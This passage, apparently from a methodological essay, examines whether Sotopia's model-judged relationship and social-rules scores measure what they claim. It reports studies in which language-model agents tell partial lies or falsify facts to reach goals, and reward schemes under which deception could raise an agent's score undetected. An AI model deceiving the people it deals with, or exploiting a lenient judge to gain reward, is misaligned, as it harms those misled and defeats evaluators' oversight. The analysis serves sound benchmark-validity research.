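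The 2023 comparison with people also gives little sign that the judge rewards conceding. Zhou and colleagues noticed that when GPT-4 and its partner wanted different music, GPT-4 tended to propose a compromise in which each would listen to a few chosen songs, while people tended to hold out for what they wanted. If the judge had strongly favoured concessions, GPT-4 should have earned clearly higher REL scores than the people it talked to. GPT-4 averaged 0.70 and the people averaged 0.60, a negligible difference in 40 conversations.

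The relationship score might also reward an agreeable manner, which is harder to rule out than a reward for agreeable decisions. Yu and colleagues describe a version of the camping episode in which their fully trained agent, playing a character called Naomi, asks to share the blanket. Naomi first acknowledges how the other character feels, and the researchers say this sentence strengthens the bond as well as advancing her goal. The sentence may be tactful, or it may be a formula the agent learned to use whenever it makes a request. A real friend would come to notice such a formula, but a judge reading one episode would not.

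To test this, researchers could edit the friendly phrases out of some conversations while leaving every offer and concession unchanged. The judge and human raters could then score both versions. If the judge's REL scores fell much more than the human raters' scores, the judge would be giving too much credit for friendly wording.

### Do judges reward undetected deception?

Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used Sotopia's simulation in *AI-LieDar* to study situations like the car sale. They wrote 60 scenarios in which honesty gets in the way of the agent's goal. In one, the agent represents a health department and has to win support for a flu shot the department knows is ineffective and sometimes harmful. Six models played the agent in 2,160 conversations, and GPT-4o played the person asking questions.

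GPT-4o also classified the agent's behaviour in each conversation as truthful, a partial lie or a falsification. Partial lies included leaving out important facts and giving evasive answers. No model was truthful in more than 41% of conversations. When GPT-4o played the agent, it told partial lies in 53% of conversations and falsified information in 6%.

In scenarios about material gain, telling GPT-4o to treat honesty as the top priority reduced its goal completion by up to 15% in relative terms. Su and colleagues' main results compare truthfulness with goal completion, not with the relationship score (REL), so they don't show whether lying also improved that score.

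They do show that a language model can detect deception when asked to look for it. GPT-4o, which could see the agents' private information, matched the majority verdict of three human annotators in 85% of cases. The REL instructions don't tell the judge to consider honesty, so it could detect a lie and still ignore it when scoring the relationship.

The short format also favours agents that lie. In the flu-shot scenario, the agent is told that people may stop trusting the department if the truth comes out, but the conversation ends before that can happen. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios often leave long-term consequences vague, which makes the best strategy hard to work out, even for a person.

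An agent can be honest and still get a good outcome. In another scenario, GPT-4o had to persuade tenants to renew their leases while their building was undergoing noisy renovations they hadn't been told about. It told a noise-sensitive tenant about the work and offered a discount and flexible terms, and the tenant renewed. A REL score that rewarded only warmth might not distinguish GPT-4o from an agent that kept quiet about the noise.

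Researchers could test how judges treat undetected deception without generating new conversations. They could have a judge score the same friendly car-sale conversation twice, changing only the seller's private information. In the first version the gearbox is sound, and in the second she knows it is failing. If REL is the same in both, the score reflects the warmth of the conversation. If REL is lower in the second, the score also reflects whether the buyer's trust is justified.

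Testing for lasting ties would require later episodes with the same buyer. If the episodes were linked, like those in Goel and Zhu's Lifelong-Sotopia, he could discover the fault in a later one and decide whether to deal with the seller again.

### The case for measuring short-term rapport

REL is easier to defend as a measure of short-term rapport, meaning how much warmer two people are towards each other at the end of a conversation. A paramedic or hotel receptionist may have only ten minutes with someone they never see again, and putting that person at ease is still an achievement. Early rapport also helps friendships start, since people rarely arrange a second meeting after an unpleasant first one.

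Some evidence supports the view that REL measures warmth. In Xuan and colleagues' study, emotional partners lowered REL more than vague or culturally mismatched partners did for all four models. Vague partners reduced mutual understanding the most. This pattern is consistent with REL measuring warmth, since an outburst usually harms rapport more than an unclear sentence does.

If REL is used as a measure of rapport, a high score for the seller who hides the fault could be correct, because she and the buyer parted on good terms. It would be a mistake to report this as a good relationship or to treat the seller as trustworthy. Researchers who use REL this way should call it rapport and also report the starting relationship and the partner. They would still have to fix the anchors before treating a 3 from one judge as the same amount of rapport as a 3 from another.

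The name matters even more when REL is used for training. Yu and colleagues include it in their agent's reward and warn that current tests may not fully capture manipulative or deceptive behaviour. If REL measures only rapport, that part of the reward gives the agent no incentive to tell a buyer about the gearbox.

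## What does the social-rules score measure?

If the relationship score gives a seller no reason to disclose a failing gearbox, the social-rules score (SOC) is the natural place to penalise the lie. Whether a rater would penalise it depends on which rules count, and the Sotopia paper describes those rules in three different ways.

### Three descriptions of one score

In the main text, Zhou and colleagues define social rules to include manners and rituals as well as laws. But in their prompt for GPT-4, they ask only whether the agent violated any "moral rules or laws".

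The human raters got nearly the same question, with worked examples that broadened its scope. In one example, impoliteness is a minor violation that deserves a small deduction. In another, Oliver takes more than his fair share when dividing up some possessions, and a rater gives him −8. According to the comment beside it, the rater misunderstood the scale, because −10 means a felony.

Suppose a man talks loudly on his phone in a library and ignores a student who asks him to stop. He is rude but breaks no law. The scores below illustrate how a rater might judge him.

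| Description | How it applies to the man | Plausible SOC |
|---|---|---|
| Definition in the main text | He breaks a social norm | Below zero, by an unspecified amount |
| Prompt for GPT-4 | He breaks no law, and many people would call him rude rather than immoral | 0 |
| Human raters' examples | Impoliteness is a minor violation | −1 or −2 |

Even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. The psychologist Elliot Turiel and others found that children think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine with the teacher's permission. A judge that takes "moral rules" literally will therefore overlook many breaches of convention, such as bad manners.

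This may be why human raters made much larger deductions than GPT-4 did in 2023. GPT-4 may have been answering the narrower question about moral rules rather than scoring leniently. Researchers could test this by replacing "moral rules" with "social norms" in the prompt and having the judge rescore the same episodes. They would need to check the new scores against human ratings, since GPT-4's agreement with people on SOC reversed when Zhou and colleagues gave it a more detailed scale.

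Later descriptions also differ. *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), which presents a system for running larger simulations, gives politeness as an example of a norm that SOC covers. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025), on persuasion in games, describes SOC as "maintaining ethical boundaries". Only the first description clearly implies that the score should detect rudeness.

Yu and colleagues kept "moral rules or laws" in their instructions to human raters. In their worked example about choosing a film, Donovan's secret is that he released classified government information online. He still gets 0 for social rules because he treats his friend Noah respectfully during the conversation. SOC therefore measures conduct within the episode, which seems right for a test of conversation.

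The felony anchor causes a different problem by putting manners, morals and law on a single scale. Telling a grieving father that he caused his son's death is legal in most places, but many people would think it worse than stealing an expensive laptop, which can be a felony. The examples don't show how close to −10 a cruel but lawful remark should score.

### Does the score penalise persistence?

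The raters' example of impoliteness comes from a negotiation between Ethan and Ava. Ava offers pizza and dessert, but Ethan keeps negotiating. The rater deducts a little, reasoning that Ethan should have given in out of respect, and this rating is marked as good in the comment.

But Sotopia's bargaining tasks encourage agents to hold out by offering buyers and sellers a bonus for beating their target price. Zhou and colleagues also treat persistence as a strength when they compare people with GPT-4. In one task, a seller lists a phone for $650 and the buyer's target is $454. As the buyer, GPT-4 sometimes opened at exactly $454, so any concession took it above its target. A human buyer waited until the seller had come down to $620, then offered $400 and questioned whether the phone was new. A rater who followed the example of Ethan and Ava might deduct a point for this strategy, even though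 Zhou and colleagues present it as a good one.

On Sotopia-hard, people did receive larger deductions than GPT-4.

| Player and partner | SOC from GPT-4 as judge | SOC from human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Person with GPT-4 | −0.60 | −0.70 |
| GPT-4 with a person | 0 | −0.38 |
| Person with a person | −0.10 | −0.45 |

A penalty for persistence is probably not the main reason the judge deducted 0.60 from people and nothing from GPT-4 in the same conversations. If it were, we would expect a similar deduction when people talked with each other, since they pursued their goals about as successfully there (6.15 for goal completion) as they did with GPT-4 (5.95). The judge deducted only 0.10 in those conversations.

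The statistics also fit a few serious incidents better than a small penalty for every hard bargain. Zhou and colleagues mark the differences in goal completion as significant, but not the one in SOC. If people had lost one point in 60% of the conversations and GPT-4 had lost none, the difference would have been far too consistent to attribute to chance. An average of −0.60 can fail to reach significance here only if a few conversations account for most of the deductions, for example three scores of −8 among 40.

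The human raters' scores fit better with a mild penalty for persistence. The raters deducted 0.32 points more from people than from GPT-4, and they deducted 0.45 points when people talked to each other. But they may have been reacting to blunt language instead. Their written reasons would show how many deductions were for refusing a reasonable offer.

### What a zero can mean

Zhou and colleagues treat compliance as a baseline, which fits how we usually treat rules, since we don't normally praise people for following them. A scale without positive scores also avoids giving an agent credit just for saying "please" often.

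A score of 0 doesn't show whether the agent had to deal with a difficult norm. Suppose a man who doesn't drink has a new boss who opens an expensive bottle of wine in his honour, and he declines it without embarrassing the boss. In another episode, a woman at a party asks a stranger whether they have any friends in common. Both should get 0, although only the man had a delicate situation to handle. An agent that left on its first turn would probably get 0 too.

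In the 2023 results, the weakest model, MPT-30b-chat, had a SOC score close to the other models' scores (−0.09 with GPT-4 as judge). MPT often failed to respond properly to its partner, and an agent that says little that is relevant may have fewer chances to offend.

An average SOC score depends on at least four quantities. If we ignore false alarms by the judge,

average SOC = −(O × V × D × S)

where O is the share of episodes in which a norm is at stake, V is the share of those in which the agent breaks it, D is the share of violations that the judge detects, and S is the average deduction for a detected violation.

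Two agents can have the same average social-rules score even if one is ten times as likely to break a norm when it faces one. Suppose a careless agent faces a norm in 20% of its episodes and breaks it half the time. If the judge notices half of the violations and deducts two points for each, the agent's average is −(0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 2), or −0.10. A careful agent that faces a norm in every episode, breaks it 5% of the time and is always caught also averages −0.10 with the same two-point deduction.

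Researchers could reduce this problem by reporting SOC separately for scenarios that are likely to involve norms. Zhou and colleagues based 30 of their 90 scenarios on examples from Social Chemistry and NormBank, two collections of everyday norms. They based another 30 on datasets about bargaining over goods and finding mutual friends, and many of those conversations may not involve any difficult question of manners.

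The score would be better if the judge first listed the norms at stake, then recorded whether the agent broke each one, kept it or handled it with unusual skill. The man who declined the wine would get credit for tact, and the woman looking for mutual friends would get no score for norms.

### Most averages are close to zero

In the 2023 study, no model averaged below −0.11 with GPT-4 as judge or below −0.67 with human raters. In Yu and colleagues' main results on Sotopia-hard, with GPT-4o as judge, averages ranged from −0.01 to −0.19. All these averages are within one point of the top of an eleven-point scale.

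Very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average score. The table shows how often an agent would have to receive each score to average −0.10 if it scored 0 in all other episodes. The last column converts this to a number of episodes out of the 140 in Yu and colleagues' version of Sotopia-hard.

| Score when a violation is found | Share of episodes | Number in 140 episodes |
|---|---|---|
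| −1 | 10% | 14 |
| −2 | 5% | 7 |
| −5 | 2% | About 3 |
| −10 | 1% | 1 or 2 |

An average social-rules score of −0.10 could come from an agent that commits one −5 violation in every 50 episodes, is slightly rude in every tenth, or commits a felony in every hundredth. Most people would want to know which kind of agent they have before letting it deal with customers. Researchers could easily distinguish these cases by reporting how many episodes contained a violation and how serious each one was.

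The small averages also make comparisons between agents sensitive to a few episodes. The gap between the best and worst SOC scores in Yu and colleagues' main results is 0.18, or about 25 points over 140 episodes. Five episodes scored −5 would account for the whole gap. The agent trained only on believability scored lowest. There is no obvious reason why this training would make an agent break more rules, so chance is a plausible explanation.

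When the weight of goal completion in the Sotopia-RL reward was doubled, the average SOC score fell from −0.06 to −0.22 on Sotopia-hard and from −0.08 to −0.28 on the full set of scenarios. When the weight of knowledge was doubled instead, the score fell to −0.33 on the full set but rose slightly, to −0.04, on Sotopia-hard. These results are too inconsistent to show that pressure to succeed led the agent to break more rules, although the first result is what we would expect if it did. Someone would have to read the episodes with deductions to find out what happened.

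Zhou and colleagues conclude that all models are at risk of violating norms, noting that every model's average social-rules score was negative. This is weak evidence because the scale has no positive values, so a single deduction in hundreds of episodes makes the average negative. The people in their study had negative averages too. The conclusion may well be true, but the number and seriousness of the violations would be better evidence for it.

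### Whose norms apply?

The example of Ethan and Ava assumes that accepting a generous offer promptly is polite. In Iran, the custom of taarof often requires people to decline an offer at first, even if they want it, and the host is expected to insist. There, Ethan might seem rude if he accepted the pizza too quickly.

Moral rules also vary. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) describes research in which Western societies tended to emphasise individual rights and personal choice, while many others placed more weight on duty to the community. If an adult daughter goes on holiday instead of attending her grandmother's 80th birthday, one rater may see a personal choice and give her 0, while another may see a serious failure of duty and give her −4.

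Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, tested how well newer models know the differences in everyday norms between societies. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each combining an everyday behaviour with a situation. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average ratings.

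All four models underestimated the differences between societies, giving differences that were on average 43% to 49% as large as the measured ones. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more accepting of a given behaviour. For each scenario, a model's estimates were correlated with the survey results across societies, and the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did better on kissing and flirting than on ordinary behaviours such as talking. This is a bad sign for SOC, since Sotopia characters mostly talk.

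Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate the scenarios without naming a society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to the same model's estimates for the United States, which ranked second for the fourth model. Americans' actual survey ratings ranked lower, between 4th and 24th closest among the 90 societies, depending on the model. By default, the models seem to apply their own estimates of American norms, which differ somewhat from the norms Americans report.

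Sotopia's instructions for scoring social rules (SOC) don't name a society, and the standard character profiles have no field for nationality. The judge may infer a country from the names or from prices in dollars, but otherwise it has to fall back on some default. Even the legal end of the scale uses a country-specific term, "felony", which is a category in American law that England abolished in 1967.

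The study doesn't show how large this effect is in Sotopia. Estimating a survey average is a different task from judging a conversation, and most of the survey's participants were students. Prompting the models in local languages helped a little but didn't solve the problem.

All four models rated the behaviours as less acceptable, on average, than the survey participants did. If GPT-4 had the same tendency in 2023, it was probably not unusually tolerant of bad manners, so the narrow wording of its prompt becomes a more likely explanation for its small deductions.

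Human SOC scores also carry cultural assumptions. Zhou and colleagues selected raters who agreed with them, so the scores partly reflect one research group's view of good behaviour. *Jury Duty* (2026) compares model judges associated with different cultural contexts with human raters from matching cultures, a design that would suit Sotopia. Researchers could have people in several countries score the same episodes, then check whether the agents' rankings change. If the deductions changed in size but the rankings stayed the same, SOC would still be useful for comparing agents across cultures.

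### Does a lie count as a violation?

None of the three descriptions of SOC mentions lying. A judge could still treat a lie as a breach of a moral rule, since most people think lying is usually wrong, but people make many exceptions. A buyer who says she can't pay more than $400, when her limit is $454, is bluffing, which many negotiators expect and the law generally allows. A guest who praises a terrible dinner is lying to be polite. A seller who hides a failing gearbox, however, may be committing fraud.

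The rubric allows a judge to deduct points for every lie, which penalises some polite lies, or only for illegal lies, which misses a lot of manipulation. One judge could therefore score a bluff 0 and another score it −3, with both following the instructions.

Honesty, on the other hand, can clearly lower the score on the secret dimension (SEC). Zhou and colleagues describe an episode in which Sasha, a prisoner, tries to persuade another inmate to confess. She begins by admitting that she once covered up for her brother. They present this as an example of a model leaking its secret. If Sasha had invented a harmless story instead, she would have protected her SEC score and might have lost nothing on SOC.

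The averages near zero suggest either that agents rarely lie in Sotopia or that judges rarely deduct points for lying. Even the most truthful model in Su and colleagues' study of deception would have averaged −0.59 or lower if a judge had deducted one point for each conversation in which it was not truthful. Lying is probably less common in ordinary Sotopia tasks, where agents usually give up less by being honest. But agents could also gain by lying in many of those tasks, and it would be surprising if almost none of them lied.

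How the scores treat lies matters more when researchers use them to improve agents. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading claim can help an agent negotiate a better result. But their reward leaves out SOC, so even if the judge had detected a lie and deducted points for it, the deduction would not have made the agent less likely to lie again.

In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) developed a method that chooses new strategies for the agent during a conversation. The possible strategies include deception, as well as cooperation, competition and rational bargaining. The method learns which strategies work from a model judge's scores, which Li and colleagues rescale and average into a single reward between 0 and 1. If SOC and goal completion count equally, a lie that gains three points on goal completion and loses two on SOC still increases the reward. If the judge doesn't treat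 the lie as a violation, the agent gains the three points without losing any on SOC.

Researchers could measure lying by comparing what agents say they will do with what they then do, which doesn't require a judge to decide which lies are wrong. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) describes a game in which agents announced their next move before making it. The move differed from the announcement in 44% of cases when the agents did not have permission to lie, and in 65% when they did. Some of these mismatches may have been changes of mind rather than lies.

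Sotopia's private instructions and profiles would allow a similar check. A judge could list each factual claim an agent made about itself or its goods, then compare it with what the agent had been told. Researchers could report the number of false claims next to SOC and let users decide which ones matter. In the car sale, the seller's assurance about the gearbox would be counted even if the judge gave her 0 for social rules.

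## Are the dimensions distinct from one another?

A judge that detects the seller's lie about the gearbox may lower both her social-rules score and her relationship score. The lie may have both broken a social rule and damaged the relationship, or the judge may be scoring her lower in general because she lied.

To tell these cases apart, we need to know how scores on different dimensions correlate and where the correlations come from.

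### The matrix that would test this

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations. In Sotopia, the traits could be believability (BEL), relationship (REL) and social rules (SOC), and the methods could be human raters and the judge. Each performance would then have six scores, and the table would show the 15 correlations between them across performances.

| | BEL, people | REL, people | SOC, people | BEL, judge | REL, judge |
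|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REL, people | same raters | | | | |
| SOC, people | same raters | same raters | | | |
| BEL, judge | **0.45** | crossed | crossed | | |
| REL, judge | crossed | **0.56** | crossed | same judge | |
| SOC, judge | crossed | crossed | **0.33** | same judge | same judge |

The three numbers come from the 2023 study and measure how well GPT-4 and people agreed on the same dimension for characters played by models. Zhou and colleagues' main tables don't include the other twelve correlations, which are needed to judge whether the dimensions are distinct.

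The crossed cells contain correlations between different dimensions scored by different methods, such as the judge's SOC scores and the human raters' REL scores. Campbell and Fiske required each same-trait correlation to be higher than the crossed ones in its row and column. They also wanted it to be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by one method, which is harder to achieve because a shared method tends to raise correlations. The pattern of correlations among traits should also be similar whichever method is used.

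SOC is the most likely to fail, since the judge's SOC scores correlate at only 0.33 with the human raters' SOC scores. If the judge's SOC scores correlated at 0.40 with the human raters' REL scores, they would better predict whether people thought a friendship had suffered than whether people thought someone had broken a rule, and "social rules" would be a poor name for them.

The 2023 ratings are enough to fill in Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix, because GPT-4 and the human raters scored the same performances on every dimension. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the methods to be as different as possible, so the players' opinions of each other would make a useful third method.

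### Training on one dimension at a time

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu and colleagues trained separate agents, each to raise a single score, so we can see which other scores rose with it. If two scores measured the same thing, training on either should raise both.

The table gives the results on Sotopia-hard, including the knowledge (KNO) and goal completion (GOAL) scores. The other agents are all built on the one in the first row.

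| Reward | BEL | REL | SOC | KNO | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 9.01 | 2.49 | −0.06 | 3.37 | 6.76 |
| BEL | 8.98 | 2.66 | −0.19 | 4.56 | 6.93 |
| REL | 8.96 | 3.61 | −0.11 | 4.92 | 7.24 |
| KNO | 8.99 | 2.56 | −0.01 | 6.06 | 6.93 |
| GOAL | 8.99 | 2.49 | −0.06 | 4.94 | 7.21 |

Training on REL raised the relationship score by 1.12 points and goal completion by 0.48. Training on GOAL raised goal completion by nearly as much (0.45) but did not change the relationship score. On the full set of tasks, REL training raised goal completion more than GOAL training did (0.53 versus 0.31), and GOAL training again hardly changed the relationship score (0.03).

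The effect therefore seems to run mostly in one direction. This makes sense if a warm manner helps people get what they want, but getting what they want doesn't make them warmer. For example, being kind to customers may help a shop assistant sell more shoes, but the assistant may also learn to sell more by mentioning a discount, without becoming any kinder.

Yu and colleagues interpret the same results in two ways. When presenting them, they note that training on one dimension also improved the others, and suggest that the objectives are "correlated". Later they call the correlations positive but only moderate, and take this as a sign that each objective captures "a distinct facet".

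The two readings are compatible because dimensions can be correlated and still distinct, as height and weight are. The strength of the correlation matters, but the cited table contains average scores, not correlation coefficients. The claim that training on one dimension improves the others also has exceptions. GOAL training did not improve REL on Sotopia-hard, and on the full set KNO training slightly lowered both REL (from 3.08 to 3.00) and GOAL (from 7.80 to 7.76).

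GOAL training made the agent better at reaching its goals but did not raise its relationship scores. This is evidence against the idea that the judge scores everything from one overall impression, because in that case both scores should have risen.

However, the changes in goal completion are small enough that they may not replicate. Yu and colleagues varied the weights of goals, knowledge and relationships in their combined reward. On Sotopia-hard, the agent with equal weights had a relationship score of 3.41, while the three reweighted agents scored 2.43 to 3.06. Even doubling the relationship weight lowered the relationship score, and doubling the goal weight lowered goal completion from 7.81 to 7.05.

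They conclude that equal weights work best. Results may also vary by several tenths of a point from one training run to the next, in which case a rise of 0.45 or 0.48 could be luck. To rule this out, researchers would have to repeat the training several times with each reward, not just test the same agents on more tasks.

The experiment shows that REL can change separately from GOAL, but it doesn't show whether BEL, REL and SOC are distinct from one another, because no agent was trained on SOC alone and the BEL reward failed to raise BEL.

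### Correlations across ten agents

Yu and colleagues report average scores on Sotopia-hard for ten agents, including the five above, and correlations can be calculated from these averages. One agent's reward was unusual because it gave every utterance the goal score of the whole conversation, so a pointless remark in a successful conversation earned as much as the offer that settled it. The last column excludes this uniform-reward agent.

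| Pair of scores | All ten agents | Without the uniform-reward agent |
|---|---|---|
| REL and GOAL | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| BEL and GOAL | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| BEL and REL | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| SOC and REL | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| SOC and BEL | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Believability and goal completion seem closely related only when one agent is included. The uniform-reward agent had the lowest scores on both (8.81 and 5.61), while the other nine had believability scores within 0.07 points of each other. An outlier like this will often produce a high correlation even if the other agents' scores show no pattern.

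The correlation between relationship and goal completion is more robust, but part of it comes from the study's design. The Sotopia-RL agent's reward included both scores, so they were likely to rise together. If we leave out that agent as well, the correlation among the remaining eight is 0.57. With so few agents, this is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9.

We can learn very little from the two SOC correlations, because a few bad episodes could account for all the differences between the agents' SOC averages. Values near zero are therefore not evidence that respect for social rules is independent of the other qualities.

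The four models in the 2023 study show much higher correlations. With GPT-4 as judge, the models' average scores correlate at 0.98 for relationship and goal completion, 0.94 for believability and goal completion, and 0.84 for believability and relationship. GPT-4 was much more capable than MPT-30b-chat, so it did better on nearly everything. Yu and colleagues' ten agents all started from the same small model, which makes differences in general capability less of a problem, but ten is a very small sample.

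### Agents and episodes can show opposite patterns

A correlation between agents' average scores doesn't show how the scores relate within individual conversations. Suppose Leah and Omar each haggle over two used bicycles, friendly in one conversation and firm in the other. Each could score higher on relationship when friendly and higher on goal completion when firm, even if Leah averages higher than Omar on both.

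| Player | Approach | GOAL | REL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leah | Friendly | 6 | 3 |
| Leah | Firm | 8 | 1 |
| Omar | Friendly | 7 | 4 |
| Omar | Firm | 9 | 2 |

Leah averages 7 on goal completion and 2 on relationship. Omar, the better negotiator, averages higher on both, with 8 and 3. But both players face a trade-off, since being firm raises their goal score by two points and lowers their relationship score by two. Across all four conversations, the correlation between the two scores is −0.6.

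The correlation of 0.74 between relationship and goal completion is therefore compatible with a positive, zero or negative correlation across episodes. Someone ranking models needs to know whether their average scores on the two dimensions are redundant, but someone training an agent needs the correlation across episodes, because Yu and colleagues calculated the reward for each utterance from the scores of its conversation.

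A friendly scenario can raise several scores at once, so researchers should also subtract each scenario's average from its scores before calculating correlations between episodes. The correlations would then reflect only differences between performances of the same scenario.

### Four reasons why scores can rise together

Suppose that a full matrix did show a strong correlation between REL and SOC. There are at least four possible explanations.

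One possible explanation for correlated scores is that the qualities themselves depend on each other. If William insults Mia, he breaks a social norm and she likes him less. A good test should show this correlation, and removing it would make the scores less accurate.

The rubrics also overlap. REL includes the agent's reputation, which is likely to suffer when the agent breaks a social norm, so a rater who follows the instructions may deduct points from both REL and SOC for the same act. BEL overlaps with SOC too, because raters judge whether the agent is too polite for the situation, which is a question about manners.

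The scores could also reflect a halo effect, in which a judge's general impression of an agent influences the ratings of separate qualities. If William seems charming, for example, a judge may overlook a rude remark he makes and assume that Mia enjoyed his company.

The last explanation is that the judge favours long or fluent replies on every dimension. The Sotopia-RL agent, which wrote about twice as many words per turn as the imitation-trained one, scored higher on relationship, knowledge and goal completion. All four single-dimension rewards also raised knowledge by at least 1.19 points, even the reward for believability. Longer replies usually contain more information, so this gain would make sense if training tended to make replies longer. But length can't be the whole explanation, because in the 2023 conversations between GPT-4 and people, GPT-4 wrote nearly three times as many words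 per turn as the people did, yet had about the same relationship score and a lower goal score.

Each explanation predicts a different result when researchers change one thing and keep the rest the same.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Real dependence | Add a broken promise to a conversation, and have separate people score REL and SOC | Both scores fall |
| Overlapping rubrics | Remove status and reputation from the REL instructions | The correlation falls, even with separate raters |
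| Halo effect | Have a vegetarian character happily order a steak, which should affect only BEL | REL and SOC fall too when one judge gives all the scores |
| Length or fluency | Shorten the replies but keep every offer, promise and disclosure | Several scores fall together |

More than one explanation may be right, so the tests would be most useful together.

### Can careful wording remove the overlap?

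Some researchers try to prevent overlap while writing the rubric. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, tested three AI research agents on 70 management-consulting tasks. Their draft rubric had seven general criteria, plus others for particular types of task. A consultant with more than 15 years' experience reviewed it, partly to make the criteria mutually exclusive. The review reduced the rubric to five criteria: data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, precision in doing the task, and format.

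The criteria probably still overlap somewhat, although their names sound distinct. If an agent miscalculates next year's revenue, the error falls under both data integrity, because the report contains a wrong number, and precision, because the agent did the calculation incorrectly. One grader also gave all five scores for each response, and a second expert checked the scores but did not rate the response independently. The design therefore can't separate a halo effect from a real connection between the criteria.

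The study has a useful safeguard, which is a set of pass-or-fail checks specific to each task, averaging 14.9 per task. A grader's general opinion of a report is much less likely to affect their judgment of whether it contains the right revenue figure. Sotopia could use similar checks for some parts of its rubrics, such as whether an agent insulted its partner or broke an explicit promise.

Researchers revising Sotopia-Eval could start by removing status and reputation from the relationship dimension and excessive politeness from the believability dimension. They would then need to have the same episodes rescored, because definitions that look distinct to an expert may still produce correlated scores.

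### How strong is the halo effect in model judges?

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for halo effects in 12 language models that graded student essays. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, which graders score on five competencies. The models gave all five scores in one response, much as a Sotopia judge gives an agent several scores after reading one conversation.

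The average correlation between a model's five scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 across models. Students who argue well often write well too, so these correlations aren't evidence of a halo effect. Sunkavalli therefore adjusted statistically for the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each competency, and then correlated the remaining differences in scores. These correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across the 12 models.

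When Sunkavalli had models grade the same English essays as trained human graders, the halo effect was weaker in the models. It had seemed at least as strong in the models in an earlier comparison, but there the models graded Portuguese essays and the people graded English ones under different rubrics. The human figures were between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set of English essays and 0.26 for another.

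| Essay set | Model judges, range | Model judges, median | The two human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human grader on either set. The human figures also rose a great deal, because Sunkavalli now analysed the same people's unchanged grades together with the models' grades. The size of a halo effect evidently depends on how it is calculated, so none of these numbers can be applied to Sotopia.

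Sunkavalli considers the comparison with people unresolved. The second analysis was not originally planned, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that it might not have been run if the first result had been less favourable to the hypothesis. Model judges appear to show some halo effect, but there is no good evidence that it is worse than in people.

The effect was smaller when six of the cheaper models scored each competency in a separate request. The median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with reductions in five of the six models. Sotopia researchers could do the same with seven requests per agent. They should also check that the separate scores still agree with human ratings, since noisier scores can also lower a correlation.

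The human ratings from 2023 allow another test because two people rated each episode. Researchers could correlate one rater's REL scores with the same rater's SOC scores, and then with the other rater's SOC scores. If the first correlation were 0.50 and the second 0.20, much of the connection between REL and SOC would come from individual raters' impressions rather than from the conversations. The two correlations can be compared because the scores are equally noisy in both cases. The test would not detect impressions that both raters shared, such as a liking for well-written replies.

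### Benchmarks with the same format also give similar results

Shared methods can produce correlations between whole benchmarks, not only between scores from one judge. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They excluded four benchmarks because models' scores were too close together and four because of formatting problems. They then checked whether, among the remaining 48, benchmarks of the same concept ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks of different concepts.

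Benchmarks of the same concept often did not agree more closely with one another than with benchmarks of other concepts. For example, rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with one another. Benchmarks of bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content often agreed poorly with other benchmarks of the same concept. Poor agreement doesn't necessarily make them bad tests, because a broad term like "bias" can cover several different things.

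Desai and colleagues also found that tests of different biases within one benchmark could agree better than tests of the same bias from different benchmarks. For instance, a model's rank for gender bias on the BBQ benchmark was a better guide to its rank for racial bias on BBQ than to its rank for gender bias on other benchmarks.

The result most relevant to Sotopia is that a shared format contributed more than a shared concept to the similarity of benchmarks' rankings, especially when formats were divided by whether a language model did the scoring. The researchers estimated both effects for benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers scored by a model), format had about twice the effect of concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When they distinguished only between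 scoring by a model and all other formats, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell slightly below zero.

All seven Sotopia-Eval scores share a format, so we should expect some correlation between them even if the qualities they are meant to measure are unrelated. The study doesn't measure how much, because it covered only single-turn tasks and compared separate benchmarks instead of several scores for one text. It also didn't control for general ability, which probably accounts for some of the similarity between reasoning and knowledge.

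More encouragingly, benchmarks can separate two concepts when their designers set out to do so. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model declines harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it declines harmless ones. A model that refuses everything does well on the first kind and badly on the second, and Desai and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between scores on the two kinds.

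Sotopia could include similar tasks. Suppose a bookkeeper discovers that her closest friend has been stealing from a charity, and the friend asks her to keep quiet. Reporting the theft would respect the rules but probably damage the friendship, so if she reports it, she should score high on SOC and low on REL. A judge that scored her high on both or low on both would probably not be distinguishing the two qualities.

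### Noisy scores can look independent

So far the concern has been that scores may correlate for the wrong reasons. The opposite mistake is to take a low correlation as proof that two qualities are distinct, when the scores are merely unreliable. Charles Spearman described this problem, now called attenuation, in 1904. If the errors in two scores are unrelated,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

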